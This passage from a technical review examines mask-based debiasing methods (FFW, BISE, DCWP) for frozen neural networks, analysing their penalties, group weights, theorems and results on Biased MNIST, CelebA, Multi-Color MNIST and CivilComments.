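Maximising cross-entropy favours the last row, where reversing the head's answers would recover the colour almost every time. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the head can be reliably wrong about the attribute only if the network still encodes it reliably. Minimising mutual information favours the middle row.

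It is less clear how often this failure would occur in practice, because a head that keeps training would soon correct a systematic reversal. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders to raise an auxiliary classifier's cross-entropy, and the classifier's accuracy stayed around 50% on a two-way choice rather than dropping towards zero.

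A mask could also reduce the mutual-information penalty by weakening the colour signal without removing it. If the head gives the right colour a probability of 0.51 every time, the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits, although the head's best guess is always correct. Continuing to train the head guards against this, because the head can learn larger weights that amplify a weak signal.

### Why the penalty needs balanced data

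The penalty would also work against the target task if FFW computed it on ordinary biased data. Nahon and colleagues derive the mutual information between the label and the bias attribute for $N$ equally common classes, each with its own bias value:

$$\log_2 N + \rho \log_2 \rho + (1-\rho) \log_2 \frac{1-\rho}{N-1}.$$

With ten digits and a bias rate of 0.99, this comes to 3.21 bits out of a possible 3.32. Even if the encoder recorded only the digit's shape, the head could predict the background colour correctly 99% of the time by identifying the digit and outputting its usual colour. To lower the penalty, the mask would have to remove shape information. At $\rho = 0.1$ the formula gives zero, so a mask can remove colour information without any pressure to remove shape information.

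### The gate and the search

In the unstructured variant, every encoder weight $w_i$ has a score $m_i$ and passes through the annealed gate described earlier:

$$\hat{w}_i = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } m_i \geq 0, \\ 2\,\sigma(m_i/\tau)\, w_i & \text{if } m_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

A score of −1, for example, multiplies the weight by about 0.54 at temperature 1 and by 0.00009 at temperature 0.1. The structured variant applies the same gate to a whole neuron's output.

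The search has four steps:

1. Start with every gate at 1, so that the masked network matches the vanilla model. (The text of the paper starts the scores at 0 and its algorithm starts them at 1, but Nahon and colleagues intend the intact network in both cases.)
2. Train the head and the scores on the balanced data until performance on the validation images levels off.
3. Halve the temperature and repeat step 2.
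4. Stop when the network performs the same as it would with every gate fully on or off.

### Biased MNIST and the strength of the penalty

The table gives percentages for Biased MNIST. Chance is about 10%, both for predicting the digit and for the head that predicts the colour.

| Bias rate | Vanilla: digit | Vanilla: colour (head) | Unstructured FFW: digit | Unstructured FFW: colour (head) | Weights removed | Structured FFW: digit |
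| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 88.46 | 98.45 | 97.79 | 15.74 | 46.50 | 97.63 |
| 0.995 | 74.23 | 99.75 | 97.30 | 17.14 | 44.62 | 96.68 |
| 0.997 | 46.04 | 99.96 | 89.36 | 27.84 | 36.47 | 92.46 |
| 0.999 | 10.02 | 100.00 | 22.29 | 23.13 | 43.11 | 19.91 |

The largest gain comes at a bias rate of 0.997, where the mask raises digit accuracy by 43 points. At 0.999, only about 60 of the 60,000 training images contradict the shortcut, and the masked network still misclassifies more than three quarters of the digits. Nahon and colleagues explain that the vanilla model sees too few such images to learn the digits' shapes, so a mask has little to recover. They quote 94.0% accuracy at the same bias rate for BCon+BBal, which trains the whole network with a contrastive loss. A network can therefore learn the shapes from data this biased, even if ordinary training doesn't achieve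 it.

Structured masks do about as well as unstructured ones, so masking individual weights is unnecessary on this dataset. Nahon and colleagues had expected masking whole outputs of the encoder's last layer to cause problems, because colour and shape might be mixed together there. This result doesn't refute that expectation, because the structured gates also act on neurons in earlier layers.

Pruning by itself doesn't remove the bias. As a control, Nahon and colleagues removed the smallest-magnitude weights from a network trained at a bias rate of 0.99. With half the weights removed, the network classified 88.06% of the digits correctly and the head identified 99.04% of the colours, almost the same as for the vanilla model. With 90% removed, digit accuracy fell to 31.14%, while the head still identified 98.30% of the colours. Colour information in this network survives heavy pruning better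 than shape information, so searching only for a small network could make the bias worse.

They also varied the strength of the penalty, again at a bias rate of 0.99 and with unstructured masks.

| γ | Digit accuracy (%) | Head's colour accuracy (%) | Weights removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.17 | 21.49 | 39.72 |
| 5 | 98.07 | 15.94 | 41.49 |
| 10 | 97.79 | 15.74 | 46.50 |
| 20 | 97.52 | 17.10 | 46.90 |
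| 50 | 93.68 | 16.02 | 51.81 |
| 200 | 23.31 | 10.61 | 52.13 |

Finding Fantastic Weights uses $\gamma = 10$ for all other experiments because it keeps the head's accuracy below 20% while digit accuracy remains high. At $\gamma = 200$, the head's accuracy is close to chance, but the mask also destroys most of the digit information.

The sweep leaves out $\gamma = 0$, so it doesn't show what the balanced data achieves without the penalty. On balanced images the task loss already favours shape over colour, because a network that relies on colour gets most of them wrong. Digit accuracy is highest at the weakest penalty tested and declines as the penalty gets stronger. The penalty clearly makes colour harder for the head to predict, but there is no sign in these results that it improves digit recognition.

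FFW's scores are also hard to compare with those of methods that use only the biased set, because FFW has access to balanced data. Someone with 36,000 balanced, labelled digits could train a new network on them, and Zhang and colleagues reached 99.03% by training on unbiased coloured digits. FFW's accuracy is better evidence of what a frozen network can do than of how best to use balanced data.

### CelebA

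On CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias attribute, unstructured FFW raises accuracy from 80.42% to 87.08%. The head's accuracy at predicting gender falls from 72.22% to 50.00%, the chance level for two equally common values. The mask removes 49.11% of the ResNet-18's weights, spread over all layers. The structured variant reaches 86.95% accuracy on hair colour.

These scores are above the 85.4% that Nahon and colleagues quote for GroupDRO and below the 91.4% they quote for BCon+BBal. They don't report accuracy for each group, so how much of the gain comes from blond men is unknown. Balanced data is also scarcer here than for synthetic digits. CelebA's training set has only 1,387 photographs of blond men, so a training split with four equal groups could contain at most 5,548 images.

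### When the task depends on the attribute

Removing information about an attribute can also lower accuracy, if the task really does depend on that attribute. Nahon and colleagues describe this with two quantities. The model's biasedness $\phi$ is 1 if the model relies fully on the attribute and 0 if it ignores it. The task's biasedness $K_{\text{bia}}$ is the degree to which the correct label depends on the attribute. They define the error from losing the attribute as

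$$\varepsilon_{\text{bia}} = K_{\text{bia}}(1 - \phi).$$

If $K_{\text{bia}}$ is 0.3, a model that ignores the attribute has an extra error of 0.3, and a model halfway between the extremes has an extra error of 0.15. If $K_{\text{bia}}$ is zero, ignoring the attribute adds no error, and the model improves on bias-conflicting samples.

Nahon and colleagues build these quantities into a joint distribution of label, attribute and prediction, and plot how performance varies with both. The plot shouldn't be read too exactly, because for $\phi = 1$ and $K_{\text{bia}} = 0$ the probabilities in the printed distribution add up to $\rho$ (0.9 in the plot) instead of 1. The basic argument is unaffected, since it needs only the formula for the error. But that formula is an assumption, and the paper gives no way to measure $K_{\text{bia}}$ before removing the attribute.

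Tartaglione's earlier work provides some experimental support. He trained networks on CelebA photographs balanced by gender, with a penalty on gender information. For blond hair, the head's accuracy on gender fell from 84.32% to 53.68%, while task accuracy barely changed, from 95.34% to 95.24%. For heavy make-up, the head's accuracy fell from 92.89% to 51.98%, but task accuracy also fell, from 90.58% to 83.31%. He concludes that gender is crucial for recognising make-up styles. Magliolo and colleagues, who combine the same kind of penalty with structured pruning, report a loss of 4.5 points for make-up and 1.5 for blond hair. Their make-up results vary by about six points between runs, so they add little support.

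These experiments change the weights, so they test the general argument rather than FFW's masks. They also show that the penalty removes gender information whether it is a shortcut or a useful cue, so someone has to decide that an attribute is spurious before the search begins.

### Two shortcuts at once

FFW's worst result is on Multi-Color MNIST. Task biasedness doesn't explain it, because a digit's identity doesn't depend on either of the two background colours. The table gives digit accuracy (%) for each combination of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting colours.

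| Left colour | Right colour | Vanilla | FFW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0 | 34.57 |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.7 | 35.17 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.37 | 39.86 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 7.68 | 35.85 |
| Average | | 58.9 | 36.37 |

FFW makes the four accuracies nearly equal. The head's accuracy falls from 96.38% to 20.27% for the left colour and from 64.7% to 16.55% for the right. Nahon and colleagues conclude that the network no longer bases its choices on the background, and the group accuracies support this conclusion. With two conflicting colours, accuracy is 28 points higher than the vanilla model's and about 12 points higher than that of the best competing method they list.

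But the average accuracy falls by more than 22 points, and the masked network misclassifies nearly two thirds of the images in every group except one, where it misclassifies 60%. Equal accuracies alone are easy to achieve, since random guessing would give 10% in every group. On data with the same mix of colours as the training set, accuracy would drop from about 99% to 35%, assuming the two colours are independent given the digit.

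One possible reason is that the vanilla model never learned much about shape. It scores below chance when both colours conflict, although that could also happen if colour overrides the shape information it has. Alternatively, $\gamma = 10$, chosen on Biased MNIST, may be too strong for this smaller network and remove shape along with colour. Repeating the sweep of $\gamma$ on Multi-Color MNIST would help distinguish these explanations.

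### What a failed head guarantees

Nahon and colleagues treat the head's accuracy as an upper bound on the bias information that the classifier can use. That holds only if the head is as good as it could be. Let $z$ be the encoder's output. Since processing $z$ cannot add information about the bias attribute $B$, both of these inequalities hold:

$$\mathcal{I}(\hat{B}, B) \leq \mathcal{I}(z, B), \qquad \mathcal{I}(\hat{Y}, B) \leq \mathcal{I}(z, B).$$

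Neither inequality determines whether the head's prediction $\hat{B}$ or the classifier's prediction $\hat{Y}$ contains more information about the bias. If the head succeeds, the information must be there, but the head may also fail just because it is badly trained. De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore state the upper bound only for a perfect auxiliary classifier.

The bound is somewhat informative because the head and the classifier are the same size. Each digit in Biased MNIST has a partner colour, so a head could copy the classifier's weights and output the partner colour of whichever digit the classifier predicts. If the classifier still tended to predict the digit paired with the background colour, this copied head would predict that colour better than chance on balanced data. Chance-level accuracy from the best possible head of that size would therefore rule out such a tendency.

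A head trained during the search can fall well short of the best possible one, as Elazar and Goldberg's text experiments show. They trained an encoder to classify the sentiment of Twitter messages while hiding the author's race, with dialect as a proxy for race. The classifier trained alongside the encoder predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished encoder's output, reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on messages the encoder had not been trained on. Larger auxiliary classifiers reduced the leakage, but nothing they tried removed all of it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports recovering attributes with a separate classifier after this kind of training, and names the original classifier's limited capacity as a possible cause.

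FFW uses a different penalty and doesn't change the weights, so its masks may leak less or more. Nahon and colleagues report accuracy only for the head used during the search. Training a new head on the finished subnetwork would be a simple way to check this.

One of their CelebA results suggests that this check is worth making. With eyeglasses as the target, the head predicted gender from the vanilla model with 50.00% accuracy, and Nahon and colleagues infer that a model trained ordinarily doesn't use gender for this task. When Tartaglione used the same architecture and task with gender-balanced training photographs, a head predicted gender with 69.51% accuracy. The difference in training may explain the gap, but a head that gives the same answer for every photograph also scores exactly 50% on balanced data, so the head may simply have failed to learn. The same doubt applies to the 50.00%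 that FFW reaches for hair colour.

A high score from the head is limited evidence that a classifier relies on the shortcut, because the classifier need not use everything its encoder supplies. Magliolo and colleagues trained an ordinary network to recognise blond hair on photographs in which hair colour and gender were balanced, so gender did not help with the task. A head could still predict gender from the network's features with 90.61% accuracy. Likewise, the head's 15.74% accuracy after FFW on Biased MNIST, where chance is 10%, may reflect information that has no effect on the digit predictions. Digit accuracy on images with random colours tests more directly whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, and it does not depend on how well the head was trained.

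## Searching with bias labels on the biased training set: BISE

FFW needs balanced images and can reduce accuracy without them. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it on biased training data, using a Biased MNIST network trained at a bias rate of 0.99, accuracy on unbiased test images fell from 88.9% to 80.6%. Their own method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), reached 96.1% in the same setting. BISE does not need the balanced training split that Nahon and colleagues used, but it still requires a bias label for every training sample. Its best result on text also depends on validation data to choose among the masks produced during the search.

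### The search, step by step

BISE attaches the same kind of auxiliary head as FFW to the frozen vanilla model, but its masks are always structured and use the hard on/off gates described earlier. The search minimises

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r(y, \hat{y}) + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(b, \hat{b}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is a cross-entropy loss that gives more weight to samples from rare groups. The second term is FFW's penalty on bias information, with $\gamma = 1$. The steps are:

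1. With every gate on, train the head alone for 50 epochs on the biased training set, so that it can already predict the bias attribute when the mask search begins.
2. For each batch, update the scores to lower $J$, then update the head to lower its own cross-entropy.
3. Every ten epochs, halve the temperature and train the head alone for another 50 epochs.
4. Stop after the tenth halving and keep the units whose gates are on.

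On this schedule the scores train for 100 epochs, longer than the 80 epochs of vanilla training on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99. When De Moura Matos and colleagues halved the temperature after every epoch, the mask search took ten epochs and accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.9%. Training the head for one epoch at a time instead of 50 also gave 95.9%. They varied four such settings separately, and accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 96.5%. All these tests used Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, the mildest bias rate they tried on that dataset.

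On biased data, the penalty also pushes the mask to remove information about the digit, so FFW needs balanced images. De Moura Matos and colleagues propose computing the penalty only on bias-conflicting samples. With ten classes and evenly spread conflicting colours, the digit in these samples carries $\log_2(10/9)$, or 0.15 bits, of information about the colour, compared with 3.21 bits in the whole training set at ρ = 0.99.

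They propose this for an early version of the objective, and the printed algorithm doesn't include it. It would be hard to apply to small batches, because a batch of 100 images contains about one bias-conflicting image at this bias rate, and the mutual information estimated from a single image is always zero. It also doesn't remove the correlation when there are only two classes. Among CelebA's bias-conflicting photographs, every blond person is a man and every dark-haired person is a woman, so hair colour still determines gender.

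### Deriving the group weights

To stop the bias-aligned majority from dominating the loss, BISE weights samples by the inverse of their group's frequency. Suppose there are $C$ classes and $C$ bias values, and the bias-conflicting samples are spread evenly over all mismatched pairs. Let the weights be

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{k_1}{\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{k_2}{1-\rho}.$$

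Two conditions determine the constants. The weights must average 1 over the training set, so $\rho\, r_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\rho)\, r_{\text{conflicting}} = 1$, which gives $k_1 + k_2 = 1$. All samples must also have equal weights if the data are already unbiased, meaning $\rho = 1/C$. This gives $k_2 = (C-1)k_1$, and therefore

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}.$$

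For ten classes at ρ = 0.99, a bias-aligned image has a weight of 1/9.9, or about 0.10, and a bias-conflicting image has a weight of 9/0.1 = 90. Bias-conflicting images make up 1% of the training set but receive 90% of the total weight, the same as their share of a test set with random colours. On average, the weighted training loss equals the loss on unbiased data.

CelebA needs a different formula because the number of images also differs between hair colours. De Moura Matos and colleagues give each of its four groups a quarter of the total weight. The weights below follow from the group sizes that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) list in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

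| Group | Training photographs | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 1.78 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 29.3 |
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 0.57 |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 0.61 |

Dark-haired women get the lowest weight, although they are bias-conflicting, because the weights correct for the scarcity of blond hair as well as its correlation with gender.

### What a weight of 90 means for variance

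The weighted loss is right on average, but it is noisy because a few images dominate it. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j r_j\right)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}.$$

If losses vary about equally across samples, the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ samples. These are the values for 60,000 images in ten classes.

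| Bias rate | Bias-conflicting images | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 600 | 90 | 741 |
| 0.995 | 300 | 180 | 370 |
| 0.997 | 180 | 300 | 222 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 900 | 74 |

Individual batches vary even more. At ρ = 0.99, a random batch of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no bias-conflicting image, in which case its weights add up to about 10. One bias-conflicting image raises the total to 100, and two raise it to 190. Momentum, which averages recent updates, partly smooths these jumps.

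With so few effective samples, it helps that BISE trains only 240 switches on Biased MNIST, which leaves little room to overfit the rare images. The small number of switches may also help the sample weights stay effective. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image and text classifiers with class weights as unequal as 256 to 1. The class weights changed the classifiers early in training, but after many epochs the results were almost the same as without them. A network that can classify every training sample correctly doesn't have to trade one sample off against another, so weighting the samples has little effect. Penalising large network weights restored part of the effect. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* made a similar observation about regularisation, according to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible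 with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021).

A mask over frozen weights probably can't fit every sample, so it does face such trade-offs. But even a weight of 90 may have little effect if the vanilla model has memorised the bias-conflicting training images.

### Results with and without finetuning

De Moura Matos and colleagues report two masks wherever they have a validation set. The selected mask did best on the validation data at any point in the search, and the last mask is the one at the end of the search. Both are as-is subnetworks. In a separate experiment, they finetune the surviving weights on the biased training data with the same weighted cross-entropy. All figures below are percentages averaged over three random seeds.

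| Test set | Vanilla | Selected mask | Last mask | Mask plus finetuning | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.99 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 98.1 | 20.9 |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.995 | 75.1 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 29.9 |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 66.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 95.9 | 35.0 |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.999 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 60.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 67.6 |
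| Multi-Color MNIST | 58.2 | – | 60.3 | 70.6 | 17.1 |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 59.6 | 80.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 26.0 |

The "removed" column refers to the selected mask, or to the last mask for Multi-Color MNIST. It counts parameters, except on CivilComments, where it counts neurons in the layers that BISE masks.

At ρ = 0.997, the selected mask raises accuracy on Biased MNIST by almost 25 points. It also cuts the arithmetic for classifying an image by 35%, from 415.4 to 269.6 million operations. FFW's two variants reached 89.36% and 92.46% at the same bias rate using balanced images, though they started from a weaker vanilla model. At ρ = 0.995, FFW's unstructured variant reached 97.30%, clearly better than BISE. BCon+BBal, which trains the whole network, also beats BISE, with 97.3% at ρ = 0.997 in De Moura Matos and colleagues' comparison.

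BISE hardly works at ρ = 0.999. The vanilla model is at chance level, and the selected mask, which removes 85.6% of its weights, reaches only 15.7% accuracy. De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that this network may not contain a good subnetwork, because FFW also failed, reaching 19.9% even though it uses balanced images. More generally, they say, BISE can't extract a robust subnetwork from a vanilla model that has none. Finetuning then raises accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5%, so most of the final accuracy comes from new training. Finetuning the intact vanilla model with the same weighted loss would show whether the mask contributes to that accuracy at all.

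Some of the error at lower bias rates is a side effect of pruning. Removing filters changes the mean and variance of the network's activations, but its batch normalisation layers still use statistics recorded before pruning. When De Moura Matos and colleagues updated these statistics during the search, accuracy at ρ = 0.997 rose from 90.8% to 94.0%. Also training the layers' scale and shift parameters lowered it to 90.1%. They left these updates out of BISE, and a network with updated statistics would not strictly be an as-is subnetwork.

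On CelebA, the selected mask raises unbiased accuracy by 13.2 points and cuts the number of operations by 55%, from 1,818.6 to 821.5 million. FFW's structured variant reached 86.95% with balanced photographs, but again started from a different vanilla model. BISE's weights also make blond and dark hair count equally, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from weakening the link between hair colour and gender. Idrissi and colleagues trained whole networks on CelebA and found that balancing the two hair colours alone raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 82.9%, while balancing all four groups raised it to 84.3%. The spreads between runs are as large as these differences, but a mask search with weights for hair colour only would be a useful control for BISE.

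### The selected mask and the last mask

The choice of mask matters most on CivilComments, a dataset of online forum comments. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. The network is BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. It has 109 million weights, and BISE trains 46,848 switches for it.

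The selected mask raises worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points, and the last mask by only 8.3. The last mask also removes far more neurons (45.7% compared with 26.0%), so the search evidently kept pruning past its best point. Extreme weights are an unlikely cause, because the group sizes that Idrissi and colleagues list imply weights of only 0.45 to 5.3 if each group gets a quarter of the total weight.

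Choosing a mask on validation data brings in extra information about the groups. De Moura Matos and colleagues describe the validation set used for this choice as unbiased, but BISE is meant to work without unbiased data. To measure how much this kind of information helps ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets, choosing settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they made these choices without group labels in the validation set, the methods' average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

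The last mask's 67.9% is therefore the better measure of what BISE achieves on CivilComments from the biased training set alone. The last mask is at most 2.5 points worse than the selected one on Biased MNIST and slightly better on CelebA, so the results on these two datasets support the claim that BISE needs no unbiased data.

The comparison with other methods on CivilComments is also uncertain. De Moura Matos and colleagues cite 80.4% for GroupDRO from another paper, which puts GroupDRO level with the selected mask. Idrissi and colleagues measured 69.9% for GroupDRO and 72.0% for ordinary training on group-balanced batches. A ten-point difference for the same method suggests that the papers differ in more than the methods they compare. Finetuning adds only 0.6 points to BISE's selected mask, but it used a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, a thousandth of vanilla training's initial rate, so the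 weights probably barely changed.

### Two background colours

On Multi-Color MNIST, BISE trains 300 switches and uses one auxiliary head for each background colour. Average accuracy rises by only two points, with gains in some of the four groups and losses in others.

| Left colour | Right colour | Vanilla | BISE, last mask | BISE plus finetuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
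| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.3 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 |

The mask makes the network less dependent on the left colour. Accuracy falls when only the right colour conflicts, which suggests that the network now relies more on that colour. When both colours conflict, accuracy is still below the chance level of 10%.

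De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that BISE's average of 60.3% is higher than FFW's 36.37%, even though FFW used unbiased data. But this average weights the four groups equally, and BISE does well only where at least one shortcut still works. If both colours were random, 81% of images would conflict with both, and the group accuracies then imply an overall accuracy of about 19% for BISE, 17% for the vanilla model and 36% for FFW. By this measure, FFW's mask is much less biased than BISE's.

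De Moura Matos and colleagues weight each image by the inverse of the product of the two frequencies, so an image in this dataset with two conflicting colours has a weight of $1/(0.01 \times 0.05) = 2{,}000$. If the colours are independent given the digit, only about five in 10,000 training images have two conflicting colours. BISE may fail because the search relies on so few of these images, or because the vanilla model learned little about shape. De Moura Matos and colleagues list interacting biases as a limit of their method and suggest that only retraining may overcome it. They leave datasets with more than two shortcuts for later work.

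### What each part of the loss contributes

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss separately on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, where the vanilla model scores 88.9%.

| Group weights | Penalty on bias information | Accuracy (%) | Parameters removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 91.9 ± 0.7 | 5.8 ± 2.6 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 6.5 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 18.7 ± 0.5 |
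| Yes | Yes | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 20.9 ± 4.4 |

The group weights account for most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty mainly makes the mask sparser, and this effect is clear only without the group weights. With them, the penalty removes another 2.4% of the parameters, less than the variation between runs. Larger values of $\gamma$ eventually lower accuracy. On this dataset, the auxiliary head therefore adds little to the group weights.

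Zhang and colleagues had learned masks on biased data with plain cross-entropy, but their main results gave the accuracy only after retraining. In the first row, a mask learned with the same kind of loss improves the trained network by three points without retraining. Part of this gain may come from choosing the mask on unbiased validation data.

The mask leaves much of the colour information in place. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new heads on balanced images to predict the background colour from the encoder's output. These heads were right 97.6% of the time for the vanilla model and 82.1% of the time after BISE. This test is stricter than the one Nahon and colleagues ran for FFW, which used only the head trained during the search. The pruned network classifies 96.1% of digits correctly on unbiased images, so a mask can reduce reliance on a shortcut that is still available to the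 classifier.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also compared BISE's ranking of filters with two simpler rankings, again without finetuning. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed filters at random. It dropped more slowly when they removed the filters with the smallest weights first, but it never rose above that of the vanilla model. Removing the filters with the lowest BISE scores first raised accuracy above the vanilla level over a range of sparsities, with the peak near BISE's own threshold. Beyond that point, accuracy fell towards chance. Pruning by itself therefore doesn't explain the gain. The two simpler rankings use no bias labels, though, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of a learned mask from that of the labels.

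### Guessed and noisy bias labels

BISE can also run with guessed bias labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second network on the target task for one epoch and use its predictions as the bias labels, assuming that networks learn the shortcut first. Samples that this network misclassifies then count as bias-conflicting.

On Biased MNIST, the guessed labels closely match the true colours, and using them instead of the true labels hardly changes accuracy. At ρ = 0.997, the selected mask reaches 90.4% with guessed labels and 90.8% with true ones. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested noisy labels at ρ = 0.99 by randomly replacing some of the true labels with wrong ones. BISE was more accurate than the vanilla model at every noise level, though sometimes only slightly. Even modest noise mixes up the groups because bias-aligned images are so common. If 10% of the labels are wrong,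 only about one in eleven of the images labelled as bias-conflicting really is.

On CelebA, the selected mask reaches 87.5% with guessed labels and the last mask 85.1%, compared with 76.5% for the vanilla model. De Moura Matos and colleagues average these results over the three best random seeds, so they are probably too high. They also vary more than the results with true labels, with a spread of 2.5 points for the selected mask instead of 0.8.

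The guessed groups on CelebA can't correspond closely to gender. If the second network correctly classifies a dark-haired woman, she is in the same guessed group as the dark-haired men. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) trained a small network solely to produce weights that would balance the four groups, using only an ordinary model's predictions and the true hair colours. The groups' shares did not converge to a quarter each. BISE's gain of 11 points with guessed labels therefore doesn't require balanced groups, and some of it may come from giving blond hair more weight.

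## Guessing which samples defy the shortcut: Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

De Moura Matos and colleagues normally use true bias labels and guess them only in a variant of their method. An earlier method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), relies on guesses throughout and learns its mask without any bias labels. Park and colleagues presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. DCWP trains a deliberately biased network, treats the training samples that this network misclassifies as bias-conflicting, and gives them extra weight while learning a mask for a second network. It then finetunes the surviving weights. DCWP outperforms the methods Park and colleagues compare it with, but in their ablation on coloured digits, most of the gain comes from finetuning, not from the mask.

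### Two theorems about a linear classifier

Park and colleagues motivate the extra weight with a linear model, of which the earlier four-feature example was a simplified version. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1. One invariant feature always equals $Y$. Each of $D$ spurious features equals $Y$ with probability $p$, independently of the others, where $p > 1/2$ in training and $p = 1/2$ in testing. Ordinary training for a finite time produces a weight $w_{\text{inv}}$ for the invariant feature and $w_i$ for spurious feature $i$, and $\alpha_i = w_i / w_{\text{inv}}$ is the ratio between them. A random mask keeps the invariant weight with probability $\pi_{\text{inv}}$ and spurious weight $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $\ell$ be the masked classifier's error rate, averaged over samples and masks. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound for each kind of data:

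$$\ell_{\text{train}} \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_{\text{inv}} + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\right)^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right), \qquad \ell_{\text{test}} \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi_{\text{inv}}^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For samples with $Y = 1$, the classifier errs when its score is negative. The expression in the large brackets is the average score divided by $w_{\text{inv}}$, and the inequality limits how often the score falls far enough below its average to be negative. The denominator is the sum of the squared ranges of the terms. The invariant term lies between 0 and 1, and spurious term $i$ lies between $-\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i$. On test data $2p - 1$ is zero, so the spurious features drop out of the average.

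Raising $\pi_i$, the chance of keeping a spurious weight, therefore lowers the training bound but leaves the test bound unchanged. Park and colleagues infer that a mask search on strongly biased data will tend to keep the shortcut.

Theorem 2 changes the training data. With probability $\phi$, a spurious feature now takes the value $-Y$, and otherwise it behaves as before. In the training bound, the factor $2p - 1$ becomes $2p(1-\phi) - 1$, which reaches zero at

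$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

At that point every spurious feature is random and the training bound equals the test bound. For $p = 0.95$ this requires $\phi = 0.474$, so nearly half of the feature values must come from the contradicting source.

### What the bounds leave open

Both theorems compare upper bounds, and a gap between two upper bounds doesn't imply a gap between the error rates. The table shows this for $D = 15$ and $p = 0.99$, with the same ratio $\alpha$ for every spurious feature and the invariant weight always kept. A tied vote counts as half an error.

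| α | Spurious weights | Training bound | Test bound | Actual training error | Actual test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | Kept | 0.6% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Kept | 0.06% | 194% | Almost 0% | 40% |
| 1 | Removed | 194% | 194% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row the bounds are far apart, but the classifier makes no errors anywhere, because the 15 spurious weights add up to only 0.9 of the invariant weight and can never outweigh it. In the other two rows the test bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the error rate. This happens whenever $\sum_i \alpha_i^2$ exceeds about 0.47, and with 15 equal spurious features a ratio of 0.18 is enough. Even with no spurious weights, the bound only falls to 27%.

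A more serious problem is that the test bound is the same whether the mask keeps or removes the spurious weights, even though removing them cuts the actual error from 40% to zero. Once the data are balanced, the training bound in Theorem 2 is also the same in both cases. The theorems therefore take away a reason for a search to keep the shortcut, but they don't give it a reason to prune the shortcut.

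The average score inside the bound is more informative than the bound itself. On training data with $p = 0.99$ and equal weights, keeping a spurious feature adds 0.98 to the average score and keeping the invariant feature adds 1. A search that rewards confidence in the right label therefore favors the invariant feature only slightly. Once the data are balanced, the spurious feature adds only noise with an average of zero. Cross-entropy is convex, so this noise raises the average loss, and the search can lower it by removing the feature. This argument needs no bounds and supports the design of DCWP better than Theorem 2 does.

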